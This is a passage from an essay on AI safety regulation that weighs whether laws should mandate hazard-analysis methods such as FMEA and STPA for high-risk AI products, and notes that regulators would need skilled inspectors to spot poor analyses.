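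The third objection is that a law could make an unsuitable method permanent. A 2018 law requiring carmakers to rank failures by risk priority number (RPN) would have been out of date a year later, when the industry's joint handbook replaced the RPN with Action Priority. AI changes faster than cars, and researchers have tested FMEA and STPA on only a few AI systems. Even Mylius thinks it is too early to standardise rigorously how developers apply STPA. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code suggested reviewing it regularly, for example every two years.

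This is a strong argument against requiring a single method, but regulators could still require a systematic analysis. The US chemical safety rule, for example, requires an analysis but lets companies choose the method. A similar rule for high-risk AI products could require the team to include people who use the system, such as the clinic's nurses, and to repeat the relevant part of the analysis after a major change.

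Any such rule would need inspectors who can recognise a poor analysis. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said they had no criteria for judging whether STPA analysts were competent, even though they had far more experience of safety engineering than a new AI regulator would have. The experts who drafted the EU code urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recruit more technical specialists. If a government cannot hire such people, companies could satisfy a mandate with the kind of worksheet that a language model can produce in minutes.
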